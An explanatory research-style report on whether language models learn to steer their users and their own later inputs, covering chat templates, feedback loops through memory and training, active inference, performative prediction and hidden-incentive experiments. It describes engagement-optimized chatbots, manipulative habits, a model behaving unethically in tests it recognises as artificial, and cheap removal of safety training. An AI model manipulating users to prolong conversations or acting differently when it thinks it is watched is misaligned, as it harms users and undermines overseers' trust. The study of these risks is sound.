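# Do language models learn to model and influence their own role in long conversations?

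## What would it mean for a model to influence its own role?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. To write a reply, the software picks one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats until it picks an end marker. The text the model can read at any moment is its context. From the second token of a reply onward, the context includes the model's own output, and once the user has answered, it also includes the user's reaction to that output.

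So every chatbot changes its own later input in any conversation longer than one exchange. This leaves open whether a model ever writes something because of how it will change that input, and whether repeated conversation teaches models to influence the replies they get and, through them, their own role.

### From next-token prediction to an assistant

Training starts with pre-training, in which developers run the network over a huge body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss. The loss is the sum, over all positions in the text, of −log p(actual next token | all earlier tokens), so it is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next. The resulting base model continues whatever text it gets. Developers then train it further on text laid out as conversations. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for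 programmers, this does not change the model's basic operation, which is still to "continue a sequence of tokens".

The chat template is the convention that turns a conversation into one such sequence. Each turn, or one message from one party, gets a label for the speaker's slot, and special tokens mark where the turn begins and ends. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform much worse with the wrong ones. With most templates, the application ends the sequence with the marker that opens an assistant turn. If a programmer forgets it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The same network can evidently write both the assistant's messages and the user's, and a marker added from outside the model determines which it writes.

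OpenAI's format for its open-weight gpt-oss models has five slots (system, developer, user, assistant and tool), and earlier ones in that list take priority when instructions conflict. The application decides which parts of its own output a model reads again. In an example from OpenAI (2025), a user asks what 2 + 2 is. The application sends the model that question and the opening of an assistant turn, and the model writes a line of reasoning followed by the answer. When the user then asks about 9 / 2, the application sends the old question, the old answer and the new question, but drops the reasoning. It keeps the reasoning if the model was in the middle of using a tool. The application can also put words in the assistant slot that the model never wrote. Hugging Face describes "prefilling", in which a programmer types the start of a reply and the model continues from there.

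A conversational role consists of a formal slot and the character and relationship that go with it. The model has no control over the slot. OpenAI (2024) specified in the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, that the application always sets the role label and the model never generates it. The character is less fixed. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into a product, draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In its plain-language account, Anthropic compares the Assistant to a character in a story that the AI generates. The character a model presents while filling the assistant slot is its persona.

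If that account is roughly right, the persona at any point depends partly on the weights and partly on the context, because the context is evidence about what sort of character is speaking. The context includes what the character has said so far and how the user responded. Suppose an assistant turns a little flirtatious in its tenth message and the user flirts back. When the model writes its eleventh message, it is therefore continuing a flirtation. A model could influence its own role in this way without changing the slot, because its words affect the later text, which is evidence for one character over another.

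### Three loops

A model's outputs become its inputs on more than one timescale. Within a single conversation, this happens in seconds or minutes and changes only the context, not the weights.

Stored memory extends the loop across sessions. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), ChatGPT's default model since May 2026 draws on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user connects it, Gmail. A tone or nickname from one chat can therefore reappear in the context weeks later. OpenAI also added a control that shows users some of the material used to personalise an answer.

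The slowest loop runs through training data. When developers train on transcripts of their own chatbot, one model's outputs and users' reactions to them help set the next model's weights. Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, published a plan to do this. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a "data fly-wheel" in which the latest conversations would alternately train the chatbot and the reward model, a second network that scores the chatbot's replies.

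### Four claims that are easy to run together

1. **Effect on later inputs.** The model's outputs make a difference to what it reads afterwards.
2. **Representation.** The model contains information about who is speaking, about itself, or about the user and how the user is likely to react. Information of this last sort is a user model.
3. **Incentive.** Training gives a better score to outputs that have such effects.
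4. **Learned influence.** The model produces outputs *because of* their effect on later inputs, and it acquired this tendency in training or in context.

Claim 1 is easy to satisfy, because even a slow server changes what the model reads next, though it has no aim of driving people away. When Irvine and colleagues delayed their chatbot's replies by one second, conversations became 3.01% shorter on average, and a two-second delay made them 6.10% shorter. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found the same pattern in 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors put a question to two models at once. It estimates that when the first answers took about 2.7 times as long to generate, after adjusting for their length, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by 1.8 percentage points, from a base of 23%.

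Claim 2 also does not imply claim 4. A model trained to predict dialogue will do better if it can tell the speakers apart and guess what each will say, but it might use that information only for prediction, without using it to influence the conversation. Finding a user model inside a network therefore does not show whether it affects what the network writes as the assistant.

Claim 3 is the one people most often mistake for claim 4. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward, or lowers the loss, that the system receives in training. The paper formalises this with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes represent the system's decisions, relevant facts about the world, and the quantity that training optimises. The system has an incentive to control a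 fact X if a path runs from its decision through X to that quantity. Reinforcement learning on user reactions creates such a path through the user. Yet a system may never act on its incentive, and the paper lists several possible reasons, including too little data, too little training, too small a network, or a training run that settles on another behaviour that is good enough.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which knowing the reward isn't enough to predict which policy even a perfect learner would learn. A recommender serves a user who likes either comedy or drama, and it can infer which from the user's past behaviour. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches anything that is addictive or matches their preference, and the recommender scores 1 whenever the user watches. Always matching the preference and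 always showing addictive material both score 1 every time, so the reward gives the recommender equally good reason to do either.

The behaviour can also appear without an incentive. Human writing is full of flattery, cliffhangers and pressure, and Carroll and colleagues point out that models trained to imitate it seem to pick up persuasive and manipulative habits. Researchers separately dispute whether training on prediction alone could go further and make claim 4 true. Much of that dispute involves active inference, a theory of agency in which perception and action both reduce the mismatch between predicted and actual sensory input.

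### A counterfactual test

The word "because" in claim 4 needs a definition that an experimenter can use. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers one by defining an agent as anything that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing what to do, if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price, so it chooses its price because of the consequences. A rock may also happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

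Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Setting off to the right finds the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70, and setting off to the left finds it with probability 0.30. If the ice changes so that p = 0.25 while q stays the same, a mouse that has had the chance to learn about the new ice should set off to the left, since it will probably slip to the right. If it does switch, its choice of direction depends on where that choice would take it.

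A further intervention can show what the mouse is after. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop adjusting to the ice, because position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues build these interventions into an algorithm that, under stated assumptions, uses experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals.

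For language models, the test is whether the behaviour would change if its effect on later inputs changed. The result can depend on whether we include the process that created the system, which matters a good deal for chatbots. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so by this definition the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes the test. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, where the finished policy is frozen and usually fails, but the policy together with its training process passes.

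Unlike a thermostat, a deployed language model can learn from its context, even though its weights are frozen. So there are two experiments to run. One is to retrain the model in a world where users react differently and compare its behavior with the original model's. The other is to leave the weights alone, let the model discover during a conversation that its words now have a different effect, and see whether its behavior changes. A model could change its behavior when retrained but not during a conversation. It would then have learned a habit because of the habit's effects, but would keep it after those effects had gone.

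### The closing question

An assistant might prolong its conversations by ending each reply with a question. Real assistants have had this habit. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 16 March 2026 describe an update that reduces "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…", and Axios reported that the May model asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions when people want casual advice.

The questions plausibly lengthen conversations, but the evidence is thin. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), an experiment on persuasion, a chatbot adapted to its partner's physiological state in one condition and not in the other. With sensing on, conversations were 0.77 turns shorter, and 67.9% of the chatbot's replies in an average conversation contained a question mark, compared with 91.9% with sensing off. But sensing may have changed much else in the replies, and the experiment did not vary the questions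 on their own. Usage logs call for even more caution. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after either the user or the chatbot expresses romantic interest, the rest of the conversation runs more than twice as long. A user who is already attached to the chatbot would both invite such messages and stay longer, so we can't tell from this figure how much the messages themselves prolonged the conversation.

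The model almost certainly contains the information that questions get answers, since they do throughout its training text. If the effect is also real, claims 1 and 2 both hold, but they give no reason to think the model asks the question *in order to* get an answer.

For claim 3, Chai's system is a real case close to the example. Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model to predict, from earlier conversations, whether the user would write back. The app then drew several candidate replies from the chatbot, four by default, and showed the user the one with the highest score. In live comparisons, this made conversations up to 70% longer. If users are more likely to answer replies that end with a question, the reward model will tend to favour those replies. But the chatbot's weights never changed, so it still produced the same distribution of candidates for any given context and had not itself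 learned to keep people talking.

The chatbot fails the counterfactual test by itself, but the system made up of the chatbot, the scorer and the scorer's training passes it. If Chai's users came to find closing questions tiresome and left when they saw one, a reward model trained on the resulting conversations would give those questions lower scores, and the app would show fewer of them. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender with the same structure. An earlier analysis had judged it safe because it optimised predicted clicks rather than real ones. They answer that if the predictions come from data on past users, a change in how people respond to content would change the predictions, and so the recommendations. On that reading, the system is influencing people in a goal-directed way.

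Suppose the habit is now in the weights, because the assistant was trained on customer-service transcripts in which every message ends by asking whether there is anything else. A later round of training rewarded long conversations but was too brief to change how often the assistant asks. Claims 1, 2 and 3 all hold. But if the training were rerun with users who hate the question, the assistant would still ask it, because the transcripts would be the same, so the habit is not learned influence. If the reward for length had built the habit instead, the rerun would produce an assistant that does not ask. An assistant that noticed halfway through a conversation that this user ignores questions, and switched to cliffhangers, would pass the test without any retraining.

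Learned influence is not necessarily sinister, and a refinement by Ward and colleagues helps to separate the cases. On their first, informal definition, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed under it. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she would not bother if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have lit the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction was a side effect. A tax assistant that asks which country the user lives in does intend to influence its next input, because it would have no reason to ask if the country were already in the context. It would still need to ask if ten more turns of conversation were guaranteed. An assistant that asks only to keep people talking would still ask if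 the country were already in the context, but would have no reason to if the extra turns were guaranteed.

When running such a test on a finished model, it is better to change how a simulated user, a second model that plays the human, reacts to questions and let the assistant discover the change from the replies. Telling the assistant that the user dislikes questions amounts to an instruction, and any obedient model will stop asking, whatever its reasons for asking were. Even with a simulated user, a failure to adapt is ambiguous, because the definition in *Discovering Agents* presupposes that the system can learn of the change, and the assistant may not have noticed it.

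## Why might a system trained to predict begin to act?

Pre-training rewards a language model only for prediction, which doesn't obviously train it to influence anyone. The main argument that a model trained this way could still begin to act comes from active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed as a theory of living brains.

### Two ways to be less surprised

According to predictive processing, a theory of perception, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and the errors in those predictions travel inward. In an older account, signals from the eyes and ears travel inward and the brain assembles them into increasingly abstract descriptions. Active inference extends predictive processing to movement. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), a podcast interview, Kulveit gives the example of someone who expects to be holding a cup of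 tea in a few seconds but whose hand is empty. They can resolve the error by giving up the expectation or by picking up the cup. Active inference claims that the same equations, and perhaps similar brain circuits, cover both responses. Kulveit regards the account of perception as fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists and the extension to action as disputed.

The mathematics starts from surprise. Suppose an agent has a generative model P(o, s), which gives the probability of each observation o together with each hidden cause s. The surprise of an observation is −log P(o), the same form as a language model's loss on a single token. To compute P(o) exactly, a brain would have to sum over every possible hidden cause, which is usually hopeless. Instead it holds an approximate belief Q(s) about the causes and lowers a quantity called variational free energy:

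F = E_Q[log Q(s) − log P(o, s)] = −log P(o) + KL(Q(s) ‖ P(s | o))

The KL term measures how far the belief Q is from the one Bayes' rule would give, and it is never negative. Free energy is therefore an upper bound on surprise, and the two are equal when Q matches the belief Bayes' rule would give.

For example, an agent might expect a warm room and give a 90% chance that the heating is on. It gives a cold thermometer reading a probability of 0.1 if the heating is on and 0.8 if it is off, which makes 0.17 overall. If the thermometer then reads cold, the agent's surprise is 1.77 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). Its free energy is 2.09 if it keeps its old belief about the heating, and 1.77 if it revises the belief to a 47% chance that the heating is off. Changing the belief again can't lower free energy further, because only the KL term depends on the belief and that term is now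 zero. To lower it further, the agent needs a different observation. If it turns up the heating and the next reading is warm, the surprise of that reading, by the agent's original expectations, is only 0.19.

The agent must keep its original expectations, because an agent that simply learned from cold readings would come to expect cold and have nothing to fix. Active inference usually prevents this with a belief that does not update, called a fixed prior. In Kulveit's example, evolution has fixed the brain's expectation about body temperature, so a chilled person cannot just come to expect a lower one. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) notes that the theory uses "surprise" in a special sense, to mean events that are both unexpected and undesirable.

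An agent also uses these preferences when it plans. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) scores a plan by its expected free energy. This is the distance between the states the plan is expected to lead to and the states the agent prefers, plus a penalty for ambiguous observations, minus the information the agent expects to gain. The preferred states are an input to the theory. Without them, according to Kulveit, a system of this kind would by default try to make its environment more predictable.

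### The argument of *Predictive Minds*

A language model also has a generative model, which training corrects using prediction error. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) concludes that a language model is an unusual active inference agent with one part missing.

1. A model's outputs are actions, because they change the world that its inputs come from.
2. The model lacks a fast route from those changes back into its learning.
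3. Developers have commercial reasons to supply that route, and there are three ways they could do so.
4. If successive versions are similar enough to identify with one another, the versions together form a learner that perceives the results of what it did.
5. Such a learner will become more self-aware, and will acquire a drive to make the world fit its predictions.

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an earlier post, sets out Kulveit's version of these ideas. It calls the claim about actions "borderline obvious", expresses moderate confidence that the loop will close, and labels the consequences speculative.

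Kulveit and colleagues list four ways a model's outputs can act on the world. People publish its text on web pages, people ask it for plans and carry them out, other software takes its text as input, and people who learn a concept from an assistant think and write differently afterwards. The path is shorter in a chat, where the user's reply becomes part of the model's next input. Murray-Smith and colleagues describe how one could model a person and a computer as two active inference agents, each serving as the other's environment, though their paper is theoretical and includes no implementation. This work establishes that outputs affect later inputs, but it does not show that anything in the model selects outputs for that effect.

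AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, objected to the claim that the loop is missing, because a model writes a token, reads it back and continues, which already looks like a closed loop. Kulveit replied that it "sort of" is one, but that it doesn't change the weights, and that most of a model's understanding comes from pre-training, where there is no loop. *Predictive Minds* likewise counts learning from the context as a minimal version of such a loop. Kulveit also guessed that a long enough conversation would make a model somewhat better at acting as an agent. That guess bears directly on this report's question, but nobody offered evidence for it.

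A model's outputs can affect later training through several feedback loops. A loop is tighter when consequences return sooner, the later model shares more of the earlier model's weights, and more of the training data comes from the interaction. In the loosest loop, a model's text reaches the web and ends up in the next model's pre-training data. In a tighter one, the developer fine-tunes new versions on users' conversations. The tightest is continuous learning, in which outputs and users' responses update the model directly. A later section covers how far developers have pursued each of these.

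Even when conversations do return as training data, they may not supply the kind of error the theory requires. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) note in *From Simulation to Enaction* that post-training typically trains only the assistant's side of a conversation. The user's reply is then in the training text, but the loss does not measure how well the model predicted it. A developer could still use the reply to decide which conversations to train on, or to compute a reward. The pressure on the model would then come from the developer's choice of what to reward, and "minimising prediction error" would no longer describe it well.

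### Must the versions recognise one another?

The oddest step in the argument is the requirement that successive models "self-identify", and the April 2023 post suggests that the argument works without it. In the post's hypothetical example, a computation inside a model produces an excellent explanation of a mathematical formula. Many users learn the explanation, and it spreads into papers and blogs. The next model trains on those papers and blogs, so if it has the same computation, training reinforces it. The post emphasizes that none of this requires the model to want anything.

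The effect could be strong. Suppose a model uses explanations A and B half the time each, and people are twice as likely to repost A when they see it. If each later model trained only on reposts of the previous model's text, the first would use A two thirds of the time, the second four fifths, and the third eight ninths. Human-written text in the mix would weaken the trend. No model in the series learned that A gets reposted, but if readers' tastes reversed, later models would shift towards B. The series of models together with its readers therefore passes the counterfactual test from the previous section, while each model alone fails it. This requires similarity between versions but not recognition. The process favours whatever people copy, and there is no reason to expect that to make the world easier to predict.

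Simulations of small active inference agents also suggest that an agent can act effectively without a record of what it did. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* compares agents that know their past actions with agents that have to infer them from what they observed. In a T-shaped maze, with ten agents of each kind and 64 possible plans, the informed agents all reached the goal consistently from about episode 33 and the uninformed ones from about episode 36. In a three-by-three grid with 256 possible plans, both kinds reached a 100% success rate by episode 38 and then became erratic, and the uninformed agents' success rate dipped lower. These agents are much simpler than language models. Unlike a pre-trained language model, they also had a preferred location, which the researchers specified, and transition probabilities that they learned by moving around. So the result makes self-knowledge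 look less essential to the argument, and preferences and practice more so.

### Self-awareness and the drive to change the world

To explain why acting should increase self-awareness, Kulveit and colleagues imagine a person whose only sensory input is a feed from dozens of security cameras. The person would find it hard to tell which figure on the screens was them. Knowing their own hair colour would help, but waving a hand would settle it quickly. Filan answered that the person could also look for the desk with all the monitors. Kulveit agreed that such methods exist but thought them slower and less reliable. A language model has plenty of clues like hair colour, since the web is full of text about chatbots, but those clues can mislead. Kulveit observed that models from companies other than OpenAI often call themselves ChatGPT, as one would expect if they infer their identity from their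 training text.

The case for the predicted drive to change the world is weaker, because that drive depends on fixed priors. Kulveit agreed with Filan that pre-training has nothing like them. A model that has only been through pre-training might "implicitly, move reality a bit closer to what it learned", but it has no belief that it must defend against the evidence. Kulveit thinks later training may supply something similar by fixing beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubted that these go deep, because people can strip safety training out of a very large model for under a hundred dollars. Kulveit accepted that humans build their whole picture of the world around needs they had from birth, whereas developers add a model's preferences afterwards. *Predictive Minds* predicts a drive that comes "purely" from minimising prediction error, but on Kulveit's later account, much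 of the drive would have to come from post-training.

### What passive learning leaves out

Several of the theory's founders reject the comparison with language models. *Generating meaning* (2024), by Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues including Friston, argues that an organism acquires its generative model while keeping itself alive, so the model has to capture and control how the organism's actions affect its senses. Because organisms can intervene in the world, they continually test their best models. The paper considers this essential to genuine understanding, and argues that the models generative AI learns passively lack it. *Shared worlds, shared minds* makes the same contrast, noting that even in a glance, an action (the eye movement) comes before the sensation.

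Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference is one of degree. They say that language models already affect the world they learn from, and that the distinction "may mostly disappear" once feedback from action to observation gets tighter.

Tighter feedback would answer only part of the objection. It would let a model learn the effects of its own messages, which transcripts of other people's conversations teach imperfectly. In such transcripts, a blunt question may often precede an angry reply because the two people were already quarrelling, and a model that had never tried the question itself could wrongly conclude that the question caused the anger. But feedback alone would not give the model anything at stake, which Pezzulo and colleagues tie to survival. *The Problem of Meaning* raises a related worry that an artificial agent built on these principles might only model autonomy without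 having it, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. These are serious questions about meaning and understanding, but a chatbot could learn to steer its users whatever the answers are. The relevant questions here are whether it has learned the consequences of its own turns and whether training has favoured some consequences over others.

### Training that is blind to consequences

A more direct objection is that the text used in ordinary pre-training already exists, so no prediction can change it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) calls such training consequence-blind, and distinguishes this from two other kinds of short-sightedness that pre-training does not have.

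Training rewards a model for thinking ahead, since predicting a chess move requires some idea of the moves that will follow. It also rewards early computations that are useful later. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it begins retrieving facts such as the tower's location before the text calls for them. The post reports informal experiments in which researchers blocked this kind of preparation in models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Performance fell slightly in the smallest models and more in larger ones, though the researchers kept no figures to share. A model can therefore prepare for later text without having any reason to change it.

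A comment beneath the post illustrates the difference with a toy model, restated here as a chat. Suppose that in the training transcripts half of the assistant's messages close the topic, and the user always answers "thanks". The other half ask an open question, to which eight replies are equally likely. A model that gives each kind of message a 50% chance has the lowest possible loss on the assistant's turn, 0.69 nats. If it shifted to closing the topic 90% of the time, that loss would rise to 1.20. Its loss on the user's turn would stay the same, because in training the user is always answering the message in the transcript, whatever the model would have written. With live users, the same shift would cut the average surprise of the reply from 1.04 nats to 0.21, so making users more predictable would improve prediction in deployment, even though pre-training penalizes the shift.

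Asvin G. and Lindsey report a measurement that fits this, although they made it for another purpose. They had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue 20 web texts and tracked the entropy of its next-token predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are. Entropy stayed roughly flat as the text grew when they sampled tokens at the model's own probabilities, but fell when they favoured likelier tokens. There was no sign that the model made the text more predictable without that change in sampling. These texts involved no second party, so the measurement cannot show what the model would do with a user.

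One reservation in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* is that models increasingly train on text that models wrote, so the data are no longer independent of the model's behaviour. Within any one training run, the text is still fixed before the weights change, so the model cannot influence the data it is being trained on. But a model's predictions about itself can make themselves true. If a model has learned that models like it write tersely, it writes tersely and the prediction is correct. The same would have happened if it had learned that they ramble. The data therefore cannot determine which prediction is correct, and the post acknowledges that it is unclear what a model in this position should output.

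The other reservation is that a network may learn to account for its effects on later inputs even if its training goal ignores them. To predict people who plan, it may need machinery for planning. The post distinguishes the simulator from the characters it simulates: a model that predicts a power-seeking person will write power-seeking acts, but they serve the character's goals. This distinction matters less to a user, who is talking to the character. A base model playing a salesman may steer a customer skilfully and switch tactics when the customer resists, even though pre-training gave it no incentive to influence anybody. Training that rewards or punishes effects on later inputs adds a separate incentive, which needs its own formal treatment.

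### A prediction or a new description?

*Predictive Minds* forecasts that closing the loop would make language models "more agentic". Whether that forecast can be tested depends on what "agentic" means. On AXRP, Kulveit calls something an agent if describing it in terms of goals and beliefs is short and efficient. For example, "the cat is chasing the mouse" is much shorter than a physical description of the cat. By that standard, a chatbot may count as more of an agent merely because people find it more convenient to describe it in those terms. Kulveit also said that one can read the equations of active inference as reinforcement learning with extra terms, and that choosing between the two frames may be a matter of taste. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) thinks it is increasingly useful to talk about software having goals, but asks for definitions precise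 enough to measure them.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) defends this view. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water", and a goal as a probable belief that depends on the predictor's actions, such as "I will be hydrated". It applies these definitions to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sometimes behaves unethically in tests that it has recognised as artificial. The essay proposes that Gemini does so because misbehaving is the most coherent way to continue such a scenario. But when Gemini takes the scenario for a trap and behaves well, that also counts as the coherent continuation. Because the explanation fits both outcomes after the fact, it does not yet predict which one will occur. The essay also acknowledges that it lacks a full mathematical model.

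One version of the forecast is testable. If minimising prediction error drives a model to act, then tightening the feedback loop should push it towards messages that make users easier to predict, such as closed questions and familiar routines. Training that rewards engagement might instead favour cliffhangers, and could well make users less predictable. To separate the effect of the loop from that of the data, one could train two copies of a model on equal amounts of similar conversation, one on its own exchanges and the other on a different model's.

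No published experiment appears to have done this with a language model since 2023. A post from November of that year addressed the related question of whether models are consequence-blind, using a unit test for hidden incentives. The closest work on self-awareness is by Asvin G. and Lindsey, who compared how confidently models continue their own text and other models' text. The base model of the OLMo-3 family showed no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, the model was more confident on its own text, but only in the assistant slot. The effect spread to other formats after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Neither method trains the model on what it has just written. Reinforcement learning, which does, then widened the gap modestly. Confidence is a limited measure of self-awareness, and the training stages differed in many ways besides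 whether the model learned from its own output. Still, the model had some ability to recognise its own text before it had trained on the results of anything it wrote, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that acting has to come before self-awareness.

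## When does training reward a model for changing its own inputs?

Pre-training doesn't take into account the consequences of a model's outputs, but later stages may use text that the model influenced, such as a user's answer to its question. Whether the model then learns to influence text in ways that improve its training score depends on which effects of its outputs the training method counts when it adjusts the weights.

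### Two terms in the gradient

Write θ for the model's weights, z for a piece of data and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on it. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. If the data come from a fixed distribution D, that direction depends on

∇L(θ) = E_D[∇ℓ(z; θ)]

Each piece of data contributes a change to the weights that would make the model predict it better. The update has no term for the effect of the model's outputs on the data, because the outputs don't affect the data.

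Now suppose the data depend on the model, so that z has probability density p(z; θ). Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, derive a gradient with two terms:

∇L(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p(z; θ)]

The first term, the prediction term, is the same as before. The second, the data term, reflects how changing the weights changes the data. Following the data term makes high-loss data rarer and low-loss data more common.

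Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of this situation in *Performative Prediction*. In their example, a bank judges an applicant likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When data shift, the usual remedy is to collect new data, retrain as if the new data were fixed, deploy the result, and repeat. Such retraining uses only the prediction term. If it converges, it reaches a performatively stable model, meaning that no other model has a lower loss on the data the stable model produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it would itself produce.

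Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between the stable point and the optimum with biased coins. Each coin has a visible label X, either +1 or −1, and a forecaster announces a probability of heads of ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so announcing a higher probability of heads makes heads more likely, and ε sets the size of this effect. Under squared error, the best θ is μ if the forecaster has no influence. With influence, θ is μ/(1 − ε) at the stable point and μ/(1 − 2ε) at the optimum.

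With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a coin labelled +1 lands heads 70% of the time without influence. Announcing 70% raises that to 74%, announcing 74% raises it to 74.8%, and retraining converges on 75%, where forecast and frequency agree. The optimal forecaster announces 83.3%, and the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time. This forecast is less accurate, but it makes the coin more predictable, and the average loss falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

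The stable forecaster also changed the coin, from 70% heads to 75%, but training did not reward it for doing so. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review with the same main title, *Performative Prediction*, call the two ways of lowering the loss "learning" and "steering". They compare stable points to echo chambers, because retraining a stable model on the data it collects leaves it unchanged, even when a better model exists. Retraining is certain to converge only if the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and the data respond weakly enough to the model. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not apply to chatbots.

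A learner has to estimate the data term to steer on purpose. Izzo and colleagues do this by comparing the data from successive deployments, but their method needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, which makes it infeasible for a language model with billions of them. Selection among models and reinforcement learning can both favour steering without anyone estimating the term this way.

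### Hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which learning algorithms respond to an incentive to change their own inputs. They call a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour auto-induced distributional shift. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would, with enough capacity and training, learn the behaviour at above-chance rates. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For instance, a recommender has an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict, but the incentive stays hidden if the training method never takes into account which users left.

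In their supervised test, the learner receives no inputs and predicts two numbers at every step. Both targets average zero, so the intended prediction is zero for each. The second target always has variance 1. The first has variance σ² in one state of the environment and zero variance in the other. The environment enters the zero-variance state whenever the learner's previous prediction for the *second* target was above 0.5. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on the second target and removes σ² from the error on the first at the next step. If σ² is larger than 0.25, a learner that keeps predicting just over 0.5 for the second target has a lower average loss than one that predicts the intended zero.

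Ordinary gradient descent passed the test by predicting close to zero. Each step treats the state as fixed, and in either state a smaller prediction for the second target reduces the error.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and randomly perturbs settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, this often produced learners that predicted above 0.5. Each learner had its own copy of the environment, so one that had predicted above 0.5 then faced an easier problem and ranked higher as a result. The loss function stayed the same, so adding selection between learners was enough to reveal the incentive.

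The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The reward for defecting is ½ after cooperating and −½ after defecting. The reward for cooperating is 0 after cooperating and −1 after defecting. Defecting therefore raises the current reward by ½ but lowers the next one by 1, so constant cooperation averages 0 and constant defection averages −½. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the immediate reward, which should lead agents to defect. Without population-based training as an outer loop, agents almost always defected. With it, they often learned to cooperate, more so when populations were larger and intervals shorter.

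The result at short intervals is puzzling because with T = 1 the outer loop also scores only a single step. Krueger and colleagues explain it with an example of five cooperating agents, each scoring 0. One switches to defecting, scores ½, and is copied. On the next step, the original defector's earlier defection lowers its score to −½, and it ranks last. Because an agent's score depends on its previous action, and agents usually repeat their actions, selecting on the current score also selects for behaviour on the previous step.

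Two controls were used to separate this correlation from the longer time horizon. The first replaced population-based selection with an outer loop that maximised total reward over T steps. It produced cooperation only when T was above 1, as the time-horizon explanation predicts. The second used Q-learning, which keeps a running average of the reward from each action. It had no outer loop, but the agent still failed to learn to defect in 10 of 30 runs. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly receives the 0 for cooperating after cooperation and the −½ for defecting after defection, so the two averages can stay close together. The agent always learned to defect unless it was given a contrived start, with a planted memory of a bad defection and a cooperative opening state.

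### A simulated news site, and a remedy that stopped working

The third experiment simulates a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learns by supervised training to predict which article a user will click, and the type it picks goes in the top position. Showing a type of article always increases that user type's interest in it. Users are also more likely to return if the top article interests them more. The inputs therefore shift under any recommender, and the experiment tested whether population-based training would add to the shift.

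In 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training raised accuracy faster than the baseline, changed the mix of users faster, and changed users' interests both faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the site. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more shift than the baseline only when accuracy was above about 60%, and less shift below that. Perhaps only fairly good predictors can benefit from changing their audience. The results held only when the audience began roughly evenly mixed and its composition could change faster than individual interests, so we can't infer from them how large the effect would be on a real site.

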